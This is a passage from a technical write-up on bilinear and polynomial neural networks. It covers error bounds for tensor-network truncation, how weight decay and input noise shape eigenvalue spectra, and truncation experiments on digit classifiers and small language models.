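The handwritten digits have length roughly 9, and the last column suggests that the bound is useless for such inputs. This is partly due to the choice of units. Dividing the pixels by 9 and multiplying the embedding's pixel columns by 9 leaves the function unchanged but gives these images a length of about 1. At length 1, the factor for three layers is 16. The extra size moves into the tensor, where it affects how ODT ranks directions. Without this rescaling, ODT treats a constant term and a term of degree eight as equally important if their coefficients are equal, although the second can be millions of times larger on real inputs.

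The Frobenius norm also counts differences that have no effect on the output. A two-layer network can compute x₁²x₂² by squaring the product x₁x₂, or by multiplying x₁² by x₂². The tensors of these two networks differ by 0.87 in Frobenius norm, but the networks agree on every input. The first needs one dimension in the bond between the layers and the second needs two. ODT would keep both dimensions in the second network, because it compresses the tensor it starts from and doesn't search for a different tensor that computes the same function. A single layer doesn't have this problem, because its symmetric interaction matrix is unique.

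### The largest discarded singular value at each bond

Applying Barthel's argument to the network's output instead of the tensor also gives a whole-network counterpart of the single-layer bound |λₖ₊₁|.

The list of products that multiplies T is an outer product of vectors, one for each copy of the input, together with a unit output direction. Call this outer product w. Cutting any bond separates w into a product of two vectors, one on each side. The part of T that P₁ removes has no singular value larger than s₁, the largest one discarded at that bond, so its inner product with w is at most s₁ times the length of w − P₁w. The rest of the error is the inner product of P₁w with T − P₂…PₙT. P₁ acts on only one side of every later cut, so P₁w still splits into a product there, and the argument repeats. Since the squared lengths of w − P₁w and P₁w add up to that of w, Cauchy–Schwarz combines the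 steps into

output error ≤ |w|·√(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

where s_b is the largest discarded singular value at bond b, and |w| is the factor in the table. This is never worse than the bound from the tail energies, since each s_b² is one of the terms in the tail energy at that bond. For one layer and one output it gives √2 times the exact worst case, because the input bond appears twice.

The proof also gives an estimate that requires no information about the spectrum. The square of the (K + 1)th singular value is at most ‖T‖²/(K + 1), so keeping K dimensions gives an output error of at most |w|·√n·‖T‖/√(K + 1). *Proper Agnostic Learning of Matrix Product States and Tree Tensor Networks* (Cedillo Vayson de Pradenne and Cotler, 2026) removes the factor √n. At each bond, its method discards the smaller singular values and subtracts the square of the largest discarded one from the squares of those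 it keeps. The paper bounds the overlap between the error in a quantum state and any state with small bond dimension. An outer product such as w has bond dimension 1, so the paper's result for trees applies to outputs. Removing √n makes the bound smaller by a factor of 3.9 for three layers and 45 for ten. But the method truncates the bonds one after another, so copies of the same layer generally end up with different weights.

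*Certified Quantum Schrödinger Control via Hierarchical Tucker Models* (2026) considers singular values that fall as j^(−β), where j is their position, so the error after keeping r dimensions falls as r^(−(β − 1/2)). For a three-layer network of width 256 with β = 2 at every bond and the allowed error split equally, the tail-energy bound requires 49 dimensions per bond to guarantee an output error below 10% of ‖T‖ on unit inputs, while the bound above requires 24. With β = 1, neither bound allows dropping any of the 256 dimensions.

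Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss to future work. For the usual classification loss, softmax followed by cross-entropy, one follows easily from the output bound. The gradient of that loss with respect to the scores has length at most √2, so on any input the loss changes by at most √2 times the output error. For three layers and unit inputs, the change in loss is at most 16√2·‖T − T′‖, or about 23 times the tensor error.

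### The house-number experiment

Dooms and colleagues tested ODT on greyscale images from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Their main model has three bilinear layers of width 256 and ten outputs. They trained it for 20 epochs with strong weight decay and Gaussian noise on the inputs. The normalisation during training divides by a single average, which they multiply into the neighbouring weights afterwards, so the final network is an exact polynomial.

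It reached about 85% accuracy on the test images, while a linear model got 23%. In the paper's comparison, ReLU networks were more accurate than χ-nets by 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points at every depth from one to four layers, although the abstract describes χ-nets as equal in accuracy to ordinary networks.

ODT could remove about 70% of the bond dimensions with no loss of accuracy, and about 90% with a small drop. Some of this reduction was guaranteed because the top bond feeds only ten outputs, so at most ten of its 256 dimensions can matter. The other 246 are 24% of all the dimensions in the four bonds, or about a third of the 70% if that figure counts all four bonds equally.

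The table gives the effective rank at each bond, which is the number of singular values large enough to matter. Dooms and colleagues compared ODT with a singular value decomposition of each layer on its own.

| Bond | Each layer on its own | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| 1, above the embedding | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| 2, above the first layer | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| 3, above the second layer | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| 4, above the third layer | 229.2 | 5.7 |

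No single layer has low rank. ODT finds much lower ranks because it weights each direction by its effect on the rest of the network, so a direction that doesn't affect later layers gets zero weight.

The size of the gap is less certain. Dooms and colleagues use "singular values" for the eigenvalues of the Gram matrices, which are squared singular values. If the ODT column was computed from these eigenvalues, it uses squared values while the other column may use unsquared ones. For the spectrum with one value of 1 and a hundred of 0.1, the effective rank is 60.5 computed from the singular values and 4.0 from their squares. Squaring alone could therefore produce a tenfold gap, though it probably does not explain all of the gap at bonds 1 and 2.

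The low ranks at the first two bonds are mostly due to the constant. Products with the constant make up about 90% of the norm of the first two layers, so these layers are close to linear when measured by their weights. Dooms and colleagues report that the effective rank without the constant is about 14 at every layer, although the rank at the top bond can't exceed ten. They think 14 may reflect the number of dimensions in the data.

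Because the first two layers are nearly linear, Dooms and colleagues decomposed the last layer for each digit and traced its eigenvectors back to the pixels through only the linear part of the earlier layers. The top eigenvector usually looked like a typical example of the digit, and the second often looked like its most important stroke. For the digit 5, some eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues showed a stroke closing the top, which would turn the 5 into a 9. Using only the linear part omits about a tenth of each layer's norm, which the truncation bounds don't cover.

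In one of their examples, an image of a 3 looked almost like a 9, and the largest positive contribution came from an eigenvector for 9. The network still classified the image as a 3, by a small margin, because many small negative contributions lowered the score for 9. Keeping only the largest terms could have changed the classification to 9.

The loss on the test images stayed roughly flat while ODT removed most of the dimensions, dipped after about 90% were gone, and then rose steeply. Dooms and colleagues are unsure why. One hypothesis is that the network has a core that generalises and a long tail of accidental correlations, and that removing part of the tail destabilises the network while removing all of it helps. If so, some of what ODT discards affects the output, and the truncated network is a slightly better classifier but a less faithful description of the original.

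## What counts as fast decay and why training might produce it

Dooms and colleagues summarised each bond of their network by its effective rank, the squared sum of the absolute values divided by the sum of their squares. The error bounds for a single layer depend on a different number, which is how many eigenvectors one has to keep before the largest discarded eigenvalue falls below a tolerance. For a tolerance ε, this is the smallest k with

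|λₖ₊₁| ≤ ε|λ₁|

The tolerance is relative to the top eigenvalue, so rescaling the layer or its inputs leaves k unchanged.

### Three spectra

The table gives counts for three ways the absolute eigenvalues could fall, with d = 512 and a top eigenvalue of 1. The signs of the eigenvalues don't affect these counts.

| Absolute value of the i-th eigenvalue | Eigenvectors needed for ε = 0.1 | For ε = 0.01 | For ε = 0.001 | Effective rank |
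|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7^(i−1) | 7 | 13 | 20 | 5.7 |
| 1/i | 9 | 99 | 512 | 28 |
| 1/√i | 99 | 512 | 512 | 282 |

The geometric spectrum decays fast by any standard. Making the tolerance ten times stricter requires six or seven more eigenvectors, whereas the 1/i spectrum requires ten times as many and the 1/√i spectrum a hundred times as many. The smallest eigenvalue of the 1/√i spectrum is 0.044, so meeting a tolerance of 0.01 requires keeping every eigenvector. At a tolerance of 0.1, however, the geometric and 1/i spectra look almost equally good, so a claim of fast decay means little without a stated tolerance.

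The measures also differ for the 1/i spectrum. Its effective rank is about 28, but keeping 28 eigenvectors leaves a worst-case error of 1/29, or 3.4%. Keeping 99 reduces the error to 1%, although the tail sum is still about 1.6, more than the top eigenvalue. Certifying an error of 0.01 takes 507 eigenvectors with the tail sum and 488 with the root of the tail energy. For the geometric spectrum the same bounds require 17 and 14, so the choice of bound hardly matters when decay is fast.

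A truncation that meets the worst-case tolerance can still be mediocre on random inputs, because the error and the output are both typically far below their maxima. If the signs in the 1/i spectrum alternate, the typical error of the 99-eigenvector truncation is about 7% of the typical output.

Effective rank is a reasonable summary of how spread out a spectrum is, but it doesn't determine how many eigenvectors are needed to guarantee a tolerance ε. Suppose one eigenvalue is 1 and the other 511 are all 0.0099. One eigenvector is then enough for ε = 0.01. If the 511 are 0.0101 instead, all 512 are necessary. The effective rank is 35 in the first case and 36 in the second.

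### What a random matrix looks like

A spectrum with a few large eigenvalues is only informative if chance would have produced something else. The usual baseline is a symmetric matrix with independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/d (2/d on the diagonal). For large d its eigenvalues follow Wigner's semicircle law, with density

√(4 − x²)/(2π) for x between −2 and 2

Under this density, about 39% of the eigenvalues are larger in absolute value than half the maximum. The effective rank is about 72% of d, or 369 for d = 512. At that size, keeping the 256 eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues leaves a worst-case error of 40% of the top eigenvalue, and reducing the error to 1% requires keeping about 505.

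In a random matrix the top eigenvalue holds less than 1% of the total energy, compared with 61% in the 1/i spectrum. A newly initialised bilinear layer with many more hidden units than inputs has nearly the semicircle spectrum of a random matrix, because each entry of Q is a sum of many independent products. With four hidden units per input, the semicircle is only a rough approximation. In both cases, fast decay in a trained layer has to come from training.

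### What a penalty on squared weights does to hidden units

Most training includes some form of weight decay. The simplest form adds μ/2 times the sum of all squared weights to the loss. In a bilinear layer, one hidden unit has input weights w and v and a column p of the output matrix P, and it contributes p(w·x)(v·x) to the output. Doubling w and halving p changes nothing, so the function depends only on the three directions and on the size

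γ = |w||v||p|

The arithmetic mean of three numbers is at least their geometric mean, which gives

|w|² + |v|² + |p|² ≥ 3γ^(2/3)

with equality when the three lengths are the same. Since the lengths can be traded off freely, a minimum of the penalised loss has them equal, and the penalty becomes (3μ/2) times the sum of γ^(2/3) over the hidden units. Bazerque, Mateos and Giannakis (2013), in *Rank regularization and Bayesian inference for tensor completion and extrapolation*, proved this equivalence for filling in missing entries of three-way data arrays, and their method recovered the true number of components on synthetic data. *Multiple Linked Tensor Factorization* (2025) generalises the exponent to 2/n for n factors.

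Because the exponent is below one, splitting a unit into smaller identical units increases the penalty. For example, splitting a unit of size 1 into eight identical units of size 1/8 leaves the function unchanged but doubles the penalty, since 8 × (1/8)^(2/3) = 2. With exponent 1 the split would not change the penalty, and with exponent 2 it would cut the penalty to an eighth.

The exponent also determines whether weak components shrink or disappear. Suppose a component of size s would fit the data best, and the loss is half the squared difference between γ and s.

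- With three factors, the best γ is either zero or at least s/2, so a component that is too weak vanishes abruptly.
- With two factors the penalty is μγ, and the best γ is s − μ, or zero if s is below μ. This is called soft thresholding. For μ = 0.4, components of size 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 become 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0.
- With a single factor the best γ is s/(1 + μ), which is never zero.

Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, worked out the last two cases for a linear network. They point out that the low rank appears only because the penalty acts on the factors of a product instead of on the product. For a product of L matrices, *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) gives the corresponding penalty on the singular values, with exponent 2/L.

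These statements concern minima, but the effect should start well before training converges. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss changes |w|², |v|² and |p|² at the same rate, because scaling any of the three has the same effect on the output. Only the penalty changes the differences between them, shrinking them as e^(−2μt), where t is training time. Kobayashi and colleagues prove the matrix version, in which the squared penalty approaches its low-rank counterpart exponentially fast for any differentiable loss.

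### From hidden units to eigenvalues

Hidden units are not eigenvectors, so a penalty on the units constrains the spectrum only indirectly. The link is exact when there is one output and the output weights are fixed at 1. The absolute eigenvalues of a single unit add up to |w||v|, which is at most half of |w|² + |v|². Adding over the units and using the triangle inequality gives

Σᵢ |λᵢ| ≤ ½ Σₐ (|wₐ|² + |vₐ|²)

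A layer reaches equality by using one unit per eigenvector, with w = √|λ|·q and v = ±w. In this case, the squared penalty amounts to a penalty on the nuclear norm of Q, the sum of its absolute eigenvalues. At fixed energy, lowering this norm lowers the effective rank.

If training also adjusts the output weights, the exponent 2/3 makes the penalty lower when one hidden unit supplies both a positive and a negative eigenvalue than when two units supply them separately. In units of 3μ/2, a unit with eigenvalues 1 and −1 has size 2 and a penalty of 2^(2/3) ≈ 1.59, while two separate units have a total penalty of 2. Two eigenvalues of 1 need two units, because a single unit never has two positive eigenvalues. The reduction, as a share of the penalty for a separate unit, is largest when the added eigenvalue is small. Adding an eigenvalue of −0.1 to a unit with an eigenvalue of 4 raises the penalty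 by 0.04, while using a new unit would raise it by 0.22.

Weight decay should therefore leave spectra with eigenvalues of both signs. Pearce and colleagues found a language-model feature whose two outlying eigenvalues are 0.62 and −0.66, as a single unit with nearly orthogonal w and v would produce. The task alone could also explain this pair, because the feature responds to a negation word combined with negative sentiment, and any product of two distinct features has eigenvalues of opposite sign.

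In *Neural Spectrahedra and Semidefinite Lifts*, Bartan and Pilanci (2021) analysed a close relative of the bilinear layer, a network with one output whose hidden units compute (w·x)². When both layers are trained, ordinary weight decay gives the same exponent of 2/3, and they prove that finding the best weights is then NP-hard. Cubing the norms instead of squaring them turns the penalty into the nuclear norm, and a convex program finds the optimum in polynomial time. The optimal hidden units are then the eigenvectors, and there are at most d of them.

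Bazerque and colleagues suggest the same change from squares to cubes for tensors. *Canonical Tensor Decomposition for Knowledge Base Completion* (2018) shows that the squared penalty is not a norm on tensors and proposes replacing it with the cubic form, which takes no more computation. The best solution under ordinary weight decay thus has low rank, but no efficient method is guaranteed to find it. In one of Bartan and Pilanci's experiments, on synthetic data with ten inputs, some runs of stochastic gradient descent ended in local minima above the global optimum.

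Noise added to the inputs during training penalises the eigenvalues in a different way. If Gaussian noise with variance s² per coordinate reaches the layer, the variance of the output along u is

4s²|Qx|² + 2s⁴ Σᵢ λᵢ²

With a squared-error loss, this variance adds to the average loss. The second term penalises the energy of the spectrum, including in directions where the data don't vary, so eigenvalues there should go to zero. In directions where the data vary, the penalty shrinks eigenvalues but doesn't remove them. Pearce and colleagues suggest a related mechanism, in which features must activate strongly enough to stand out from the noise, and they find lower-rank spectra with more noise.

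### Predicted spectra for quadratic networks

Three recent papers predict the whole learned spectrum. They study networks whose hidden units compute (w·x)² minus its mean and whose output weights are all fixed at the same positive value, so the interaction matrix S has no negative eigenvalues. The inputs are independent Gaussian vectors. The labels come from a target matrix S⋆, which also has no negative eigenvalues, with added Gaussian noise of variance Δ. Training minimises the squared error plus a squared-weight penalty.

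Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *The Nuclear Route*, prove that the penalty becomes a nuclear norm on S. They also derive the spectrum that results when the number of examples n grows in proportion to d² and the network has at least d hidden units. In this limit the learned matrix has the same spectrum as

(S⋆ + δZ − τI)₊

where Z is the random symmetric matrix from the baseline, δ is a noise level, τ is a threshold that depends on the weight decay, and the subscript means setting negative eigenvalues to zero. Training thus returns a noisy copy of the target with a fixed amount subtracted from each eigenvalue. Extra hidden units beyond d make no difference if one adjusts the penalty to match. The problem also has no local minima other than global ones, and simulations matched the prediction at sizes as small as d = 50.

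Erba and colleagues note that the result extends to output weights of +1 and −1, with at least d of each. This covers a one-output bilinear layer with fixed output weights and at least d hidden units, because each hidden unit is a difference of two squares.

In *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025) assume that the eigenvalues of S⋆ follow a power law i^(−γ) with γ > 1/2. They conjecture that the equations extend to other numbers of examples, and simulations with up to 800 inputs support this. The table shows how the learned spectrum changes as the number of examples grows.

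| Weight decay | Examples | Learned spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Fewer than d | Many zeros and part of a semicircle; nothing learned |
| Weak | Between d and d² | Outliers above a bulk of noise eigenvalues |
| Weak | About d² | A large semicircular bulk that swamps the outliers |
| Weak | Between d² and d^(2γ+1) | More outliers and a shrinking bulk |
| Weak | More than d^(2γ+1) | A slightly perturbed copy of the target |
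| Strong | Few | All zeros |
| Strong | More | Outliers, and zeros elsewhere |
| Strong | Most | The target, shifted down |

The outlier eigenvalues correspond to learned features and the bulk to learned noise. The spectrum is best suited to truncation when the penalty is just strong enough to set the bulk to exactly zero and leave the outliers, because dropping a zero eigenvalue adds no error. For much of the middle range of training-set sizes, this penalty also minimises the test error.

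With weak decay, the theory doesn't guarantee that a few eigenvectors suffice. When the number of examples n exceeds about d², the noise level δ is roughly √(Δd²/(4n)), and a feature stands out if its target eigenvalue exceeds δ. For d = 512, a million examples, Δ = 0.5 and γ = 1, about 125 features stand out, and the noise bulk extends to roughly 1.6% of the top eigenvalue. Keeping all the learned features therefore still misses a worst-case tolerance of 1%, because of eigenvalues unrelated to the task. Four times as many examples would halve the noise.

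*How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (Girardin, Troiani and colleagues, 2026) adds a limit on width. With p < d hidden units, the learned matrix has rank at most p, and the prediction is the same noisy, shifted target truncated to its p largest eigenvalues. At small widths, the test error falls as p^(1−2γ), the same rate as the target's tail energy, so for γ = 1 doubling the width halves the error.

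The same analysis also covers truncation after training, where the layer is trained at full width and only its largest eigenvalues are kept. With weak decay and n < d^(1+2γ) examples, the test error reaches the best possible scaling if the number of eigenvalues kept is of order (n/d)^(1/(2γ)). Outside that range, truncation doesn't improve the scaling because there is no overfitting to remove. Where truncation does help, it also makes the layer less faithful to the original.

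The formula for narrow networks was derived with a method from statistical physics and has not been proved, because the rank limit makes the problem non-convex. Girardin and colleagues do not claim that their exponents carry over to realistic deep networks. For the question of decay, the larger gap is that all the power laws here are assumptions about the target. The learned spectrum gets its decay from the task, and training adds noise and a threshold.

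### Where the argument for low rank is weakest

Some tasks need many eigenvectors. If an output depends on a hundred orthogonal features through x₁² + … + x₁₀₀², all hundred nonzero eigenvalues equal 1, and by the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem any symmetric matrix of lower rank is off by at least 1 on some unit input. Weight decay can reduce the number of nonzero eigenvalues only by making the layer drop some of the features. In a running example of Erba and colleagues, the target consists of random hidden units, one for every five inputs. With 512 inputs, there are about 102 nonzero eigenvalues, the smallest about 15% of the largest, so a 1% tolerance requires all of them.

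The penalty also applies to the layer as a whole, not to each output direction separately. Each surviving hidden unit adds at most 2 to the rank of an interaction matrix. For a layer with 512 inputs, this guarantees a zero eigenvalue only when fewer than 256 units survive, and a rank of 20 or less only when at most 10 do. A layer that serves hundreds of outputs is unlikely to shrink that far. An output could still depend on only a few of the surviving units, but the squared penalty doesn't encourage this, because it depends only on the length of each column of P and not on how that length is divided among the outputs.

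The derivation above assumed plain gradient descent, but language models usually train with AdamW, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each step and separately applies a gradient step that Adam has rescaled. Under plain gradient descent, the loss gradient on each of a unit's three weight vectors is proportional to the product of the lengths of the other two. If all three have length r, the gradient is proportional to r² and the decay to r, so decay outweighs the gradient for small enough units, however useful they would be if they grew. Adam divides each gradient entry by a running average of its recent size, which cancels most of the factor r². A small unit with a consistent gradient can then keep growing, and decay mainly removes weights whose gradients are mostly noise. The equivalence with an exponent of 2/3 no longer holds, and no simple penalty replaces it.

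The effect can still occur in practice. Kobayashi and colleagues extend their exponential result to momentum and to decay applied separately from the gradient, so separate decay does not by itself prevent the effect. In their experiments on attention layers, which contain products of two weight matrices, weight decay as normally used significantly reduced rank, even when the model never saw the same data twice. They also cite a decay strength of 0.1 for GPT-3, LLaMA and LLaMA 2, and report signs of the same effect in LLaMA 2's published weights.

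However, the lower rank could make language models worse, and Kobayashi and colleagues saw advantages in setting the weight decay for attention layers separately from the rest of the network. A bilinear layer has three factors instead of two, so under plain gradient descent the pressure towards few components would be stronger than in attention, and the risk of losing useful features would probably be greater too.

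## Spectra and truncation results in trained models

Small image classifiers give the clearest evidence that training can produce a few large eigenvalues. Pearce and colleagues trained networks with a linear embedding, a bilinear layer and a linear output map on MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST. Setting u to the direction of each class score gives ten interaction matrices per network. In the later of their two papers, each digit's matrix has 512 eigenvalues, and the plots show only a small fraction clearly above or below zero.

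### Truncating a digit classifier

The eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are recognisable patterns. For the digit 5, the two eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, each in a different position, and the next two respond to the bottom part of the digit. An eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue responds to an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 has its horizontal stroke.

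In their 2024 paper, Pearce and colleagues found that keeping ten eigenvectors per digit left the classifier within 1% of its full accuracy, and that the drop in accuracy shrank roughly exponentially as they kept more. A 1% drop would be large for this task. The full model misclassified only about 2% of the validation images, so one more percentage point would raise the number of mistakes by half.

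The later paper truncated classifiers of several widths, with five training runs for each width. The accuracy after truncation depended on the number of eigenvectors kept and hardly at all on the width. With a handful of eigenvectors, accuracy fell by 0.01 percentage points, or one of MNIST's 10,000 test images. This is a net count, so the truncated model could have misclassified five images that the full model got right and correctly classified four that the full model got wrong. The two papers' results are hard to compare because the later one doesn't state how many eigenvectors make a handful, and the noise, weight decay and training schedule differed.

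Both truncation experiments used digits. For Fashion-MNIST, Pearce and colleagues show only the top eigenvectors, which pick out edges such as the gap between trouser legs. Clothes are harder to classify than digits, so a truncated clothing classifier may well need more eigenvectors.

Some of the eigenvectors that matter have negative eigenvalues. In the 2024 classifier, the three images with the strongest response to the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector responded to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, so the contributions of the two eigenvectors probably cancel on a 4. In the later paper, a badly drawn 5 got about equal positive contributions to the scores for 5, 6 and 8. The network still classified it correctly because negative contributions lowered the score for 5 far less than the scores for 6 and 8. Truncation by absolute value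 keeps eigenvectors of both signs, but selecting only those that look like the digit would lose these negative contributions.

The top eigenvectors are also similar across training runs. In the later paper, Pearce and colleagues compared the top eigenvectors of models with the same width and found cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, with higher values for wider models. In the earlier paper, they used a more generous test, searching each new model for the best match to a given eigenvector. Similarities were about 0.9 for the top five or so eigenvectors per digit, but 0.5 to 0.6 between a model of width 30 and one of width 300. Two random patterns over 784 pixels would rarely have a cosine similarity above 0.1, so these eigenvectors come from the task, not the random starting weights.

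Two runs with similar eigenvectors can still compute noticeably different functions. If two unit vectors q and q′ have cosine c, the nonzero eigenvalues of qqᵀ − q′q′ᵀ are ±√(1 − c²), or about ±0.53 for c = 0.85. So if two runs have the same top eigenvalue and their top eigenvectors have cosine 0.85, the corresponding terms differ by about half that eigenvalue on some unit input.

Abohwo and Mosen found a few dominant eigenvalues for the digits 5 to 9 in a layer with their own activation function. The most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear layer, and the rest had at least 0.5. With their settings, the activation function maps z to (z − 0.01·sign(z))/(1 + 0.5|z|), which gives 0.66 for z = 1 and 1.67 for z = 10. Because this function is nonlinear, the layer's output is not exactly a quadratic form, and the discarded eigenvalues don't bound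 the truncation error. If the interaction matrix leaves the function out, it is wrong on such inputs even before truncation.

### A task with a rank-one answer

The task for the classifier that compares images with a target digit and its negative comes from a 2023 challenge by Stephen Casper. Researchers had to work out the rule behind a network's labels, and the target was an image of a 1. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge by combining methods that relied on the dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues couldn't decompose the original network because it had a different architecture, so they trained a bilinear one on the same task.

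The top eigenvector of its True-minus-False matrix was enough to do the task. Two other eigenvectors sharpened the decision boundary on the training images. One of them, with a negative eigenvalue, seemed to penalise diagonal strokes. Both disappeared with stronger regularisation.

A single eigenvector is about what one would expect here. Subtracting ½ from every pixel turns the target t into t − ½ and its negative into ½ − t, which is the same vector with the opposite sign. The squared dot product with t − ½ is therefore large for both, and the layer's biases can supply the shift and the threshold. The experiment shows that the eigendecomposition finds a rank-one rule when the task has one, but it is only weak evidence about the spectra that other tasks produce.

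### Input noise, weight decay and shifted images

In the main text of the later paper, Pearce and colleagues state that training with more Gaussian input noise gives a lower-rank spectrum, and they cite Appendix E for this. But when they measure the effective rank in that appendix, they find that noise increases the number of important eigenvectors and weight decay reduces it.

The appendix is better evidence because it includes the measurement, although only as a plot. Noise also made the eigenvectors sparser, so each one relies on fewer pixels, and the main text may confuse the two effects.

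Theory doesn't settle whether noise lowers the effective rank. The variance that noise adds to the output acts as a penalty on the squared eigenvalues. This penalty pushes eigenvalues towards zero in directions where the images don't vary, which lowers the effective rank. But it also favours a flatter spectrum, because for a fixed sum of absolute eigenvalues, the sum of squares is smallest when the absolute values are all equal.

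Weight decay consistently set much of the long tail of small eigenvalues to zero and left the top eigenvectors about the same, as the theory of squared-weight penalties predicts. In the 2024 paper, weight decay alone reduced accuracy, while noise alone raised it from 98.05% to 98.34%. With both, accuracy was the same as with neither.

Pearce and colleagues also found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, had little effect on the eigenvectors even at rates above 0.5. Shifting the training images by up to 7 pixels in each direction raised the rank, because the network used separate eigenvectors to detect the same stroke in different places. Objects in ordinary photographs, unlike the centred digits of MNIST, can appear anywhere in the image, so the spectra of models trained on photographs may decay more slowly.

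### Features of language models

A language model doesn't have ten natural output directions, so in the 2024 paper Pearce and colleagues chose one. They used the direction for "swim" relative to other verbs in a one-layer model trained on TinyStories. One eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue responded to stories about aquatic animals, and one with a negative eigenvalue responded to water people don't swim in, such as rain, puddles and baths. Another with a large negative eigenvalue responded to words related to swimming and lowered the score for "swim". They suggest that this eigenvector cancels a cruder prediction from earlier in the model. They did not measure how well a truncated matrix predicts the score.

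The later paper used sparse autoencoder features as output directions in three bilinear transformers, each studied at about two-thirds of its depth. One had 6 layers and about 33 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories. The other two had 12 and 16 layers, with 162 and 335 million parameters, and were trained on about 32 billion tokens of FineWeb, a dataset of web text. For each feature, the paper computed the correlation between the feature's activation and the output of the truncated matrix.

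With one eigenvector, the correlation between the truncated output and the activation averaged about 0.65, and it rose steadily with more eigenvectors. With two, most features had a correlation above 0.75. A correlation of 0.65 means the truncated output explains 42% of the variance in the activation, and 0.75 means it explains 56%. Low correlations occurred mostly for features with weak activations.

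They calculated these correlations only over inputs where the feature was active. An autoencoder for the smallest model has 2,048 features and keeps 30 active at a time, so the average feature is active on about 1.5% of inputs. Pearce and colleagues left out the other inputs because noise dominates there, and they note that the correlations are generally lower.

The correlation leaves out inputs where the feature is off, which probably makes truncation look better than it is. An input that strongly activates a feature has to line up with eigenvectors that have large positive eigenvalues, because small eigenvalues, however many there are, can't produce a large output on a unit input. Negative eigenvalues matter on the omitted inputs, where they can keep the feature off.

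A negation feature in layer 4 of the TinyStories model has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. It makes positive words such as "good" more likely. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example.

Suppose that n and s are orthogonal unit vectors for negation and negative sentiment, and that the two eigenvectors are (n + s)/√2, with eigenvalue 0.62, and (n − s)/√2, with eigenvalue −0.66. The input s or n alone gives (0.62 − 0.66)/2 = −0.02, while the input (n + s)/√2 gives 0.62. The output is therefore large and positive only when both are present, like a logical AND.

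Truncating this matrix to rank one keeps the eigenvalue −0.66, which has the larger absolute value, so the truncated output is never positive. Keeping only the eigenvalue 0.62 gives an output of 0.31 for sentiment alone, where the full output is close to zero. A correlation computed only over active inputs would not reflect this error, because the feature is off on such inputs. With both eigenvectors, the correlation was 0.66 over all active inputs and 0.76 at large activations.

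The correlations also depend on how long the autoencoder trains. For the 16-layer model, Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders, each for twice as long as the one before, and truncated each feature's matrix to two eigenvectors. The table gives each autoencoder's reconstruction error as a share of the variance, and a score for how much of the language model's performance remains when the reconstruction replaces the layer's output.

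| Relative training time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Performance recovered | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Average correlation with two eigenvectors | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

All five columns use the same bilinear layer and differ only in the output directions. Whether a few eigenvectors are enough therefore depends on which outputs one reads, and the usual quality measures for autoencoders barely reflect this difference. The last doubling of training time still raised the correlation by 0.07, so longer training may raise it further. These autoencoders had 16 features per dimension instead of 4, which might explain why even the best average is lower than in the main experiment.

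The best autoencoder leaves 15% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, even with an exact matrix for every feature.

### Why accuracy and correlation don't bound the error

A truncated classifier keeps its accuracy as long as the right class still has the highest score, even if all the scores change a lot. If truncation changed no prediction on 10,000 test images, one could be 95% confident that it would change fewer than 0.03% of predictions on new images from the same source. This result would not limit how far the scores move, or how often predictions change on other inputs, such as images with an adversarial mask.

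Correlation ignores scale, so a truncated output that is half the true output on every input still has a correlation of 1. Even when the scale is right, the same correlation can go with very different worst-case errors. For inputs x with independent standard normal entries, the covariance of xᵀAx and xᵀBx is 2tr(AB) for symmetric A and B. Applying this to Q and its truncation gives

correlation = √((λ₁² + … + λₖ²)/(λ₁² + … + λ_d²))

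so on such inputs the correlation depends only on the share of the energy that the kept eigenvectors hold. The table compares two spectra with d = 512, truncated to one eigenvector.

| Absolute eigenvalues | Correlation | Worst-case error, as a share of the largest output |
|---|---|---|
| One of 1 and 511 of 0.05 | 0.66 | 5% |
| 1, 0.99 and 0.54, and the rest zero | 0.66 | 99% |

On real data, the correlation can be higher or lower than this formula gives. If the inputs never vary along the second eigenvector of the second spectrum, the correlation rises, but the worst-case error is still 99%.

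Calculating the worst-case error for one output requires the largest discarded eigenvalue. Pearce and colleagues plot their spectra, as do Abohwo and Mosen, but none of their papers gives this eigenvalue as a number. One can estimate it for the negation feature.

Pearce and colleagues report that the interactions between pairs of input features have a standard deviation of about 0.004. Each interaction is fᵀQg, where f and g are the unit vectors for two features. If these vectors are spread evenly over the model's 512 dimensions, the variance of fᵀQg is the total energy of Q divided by 512², so the total energy is (0.004 × 512)² ≈ 4.2. The two outlying eigenvalues contribute 0.82, about a fifth of the total.

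The squares of the other 510 eigenvalues sum to the remaining 3.4, so these eigenvalues have a root mean square of about 0.08, and the largest is at least that large in magnitude. If they follow the semicircle law, the largest is about twice the root mean square, or 0.16. The worst-case error after keeping two eigenvectors would then be about a quarter of the top eigenvalue. Without the semicircle assumption, it would still be at least an eighth.

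This estimate is rough, because feature vectors are not spread evenly and 0.004 has only one significant digit. It gives a correlation of about 0.44 on random inputs. The measured correlation of 0.66 is higher, perhaps because real inputs line up with the top eigenvectors, or because the measurement used only active inputs.

### Modular arithmetic and gene data

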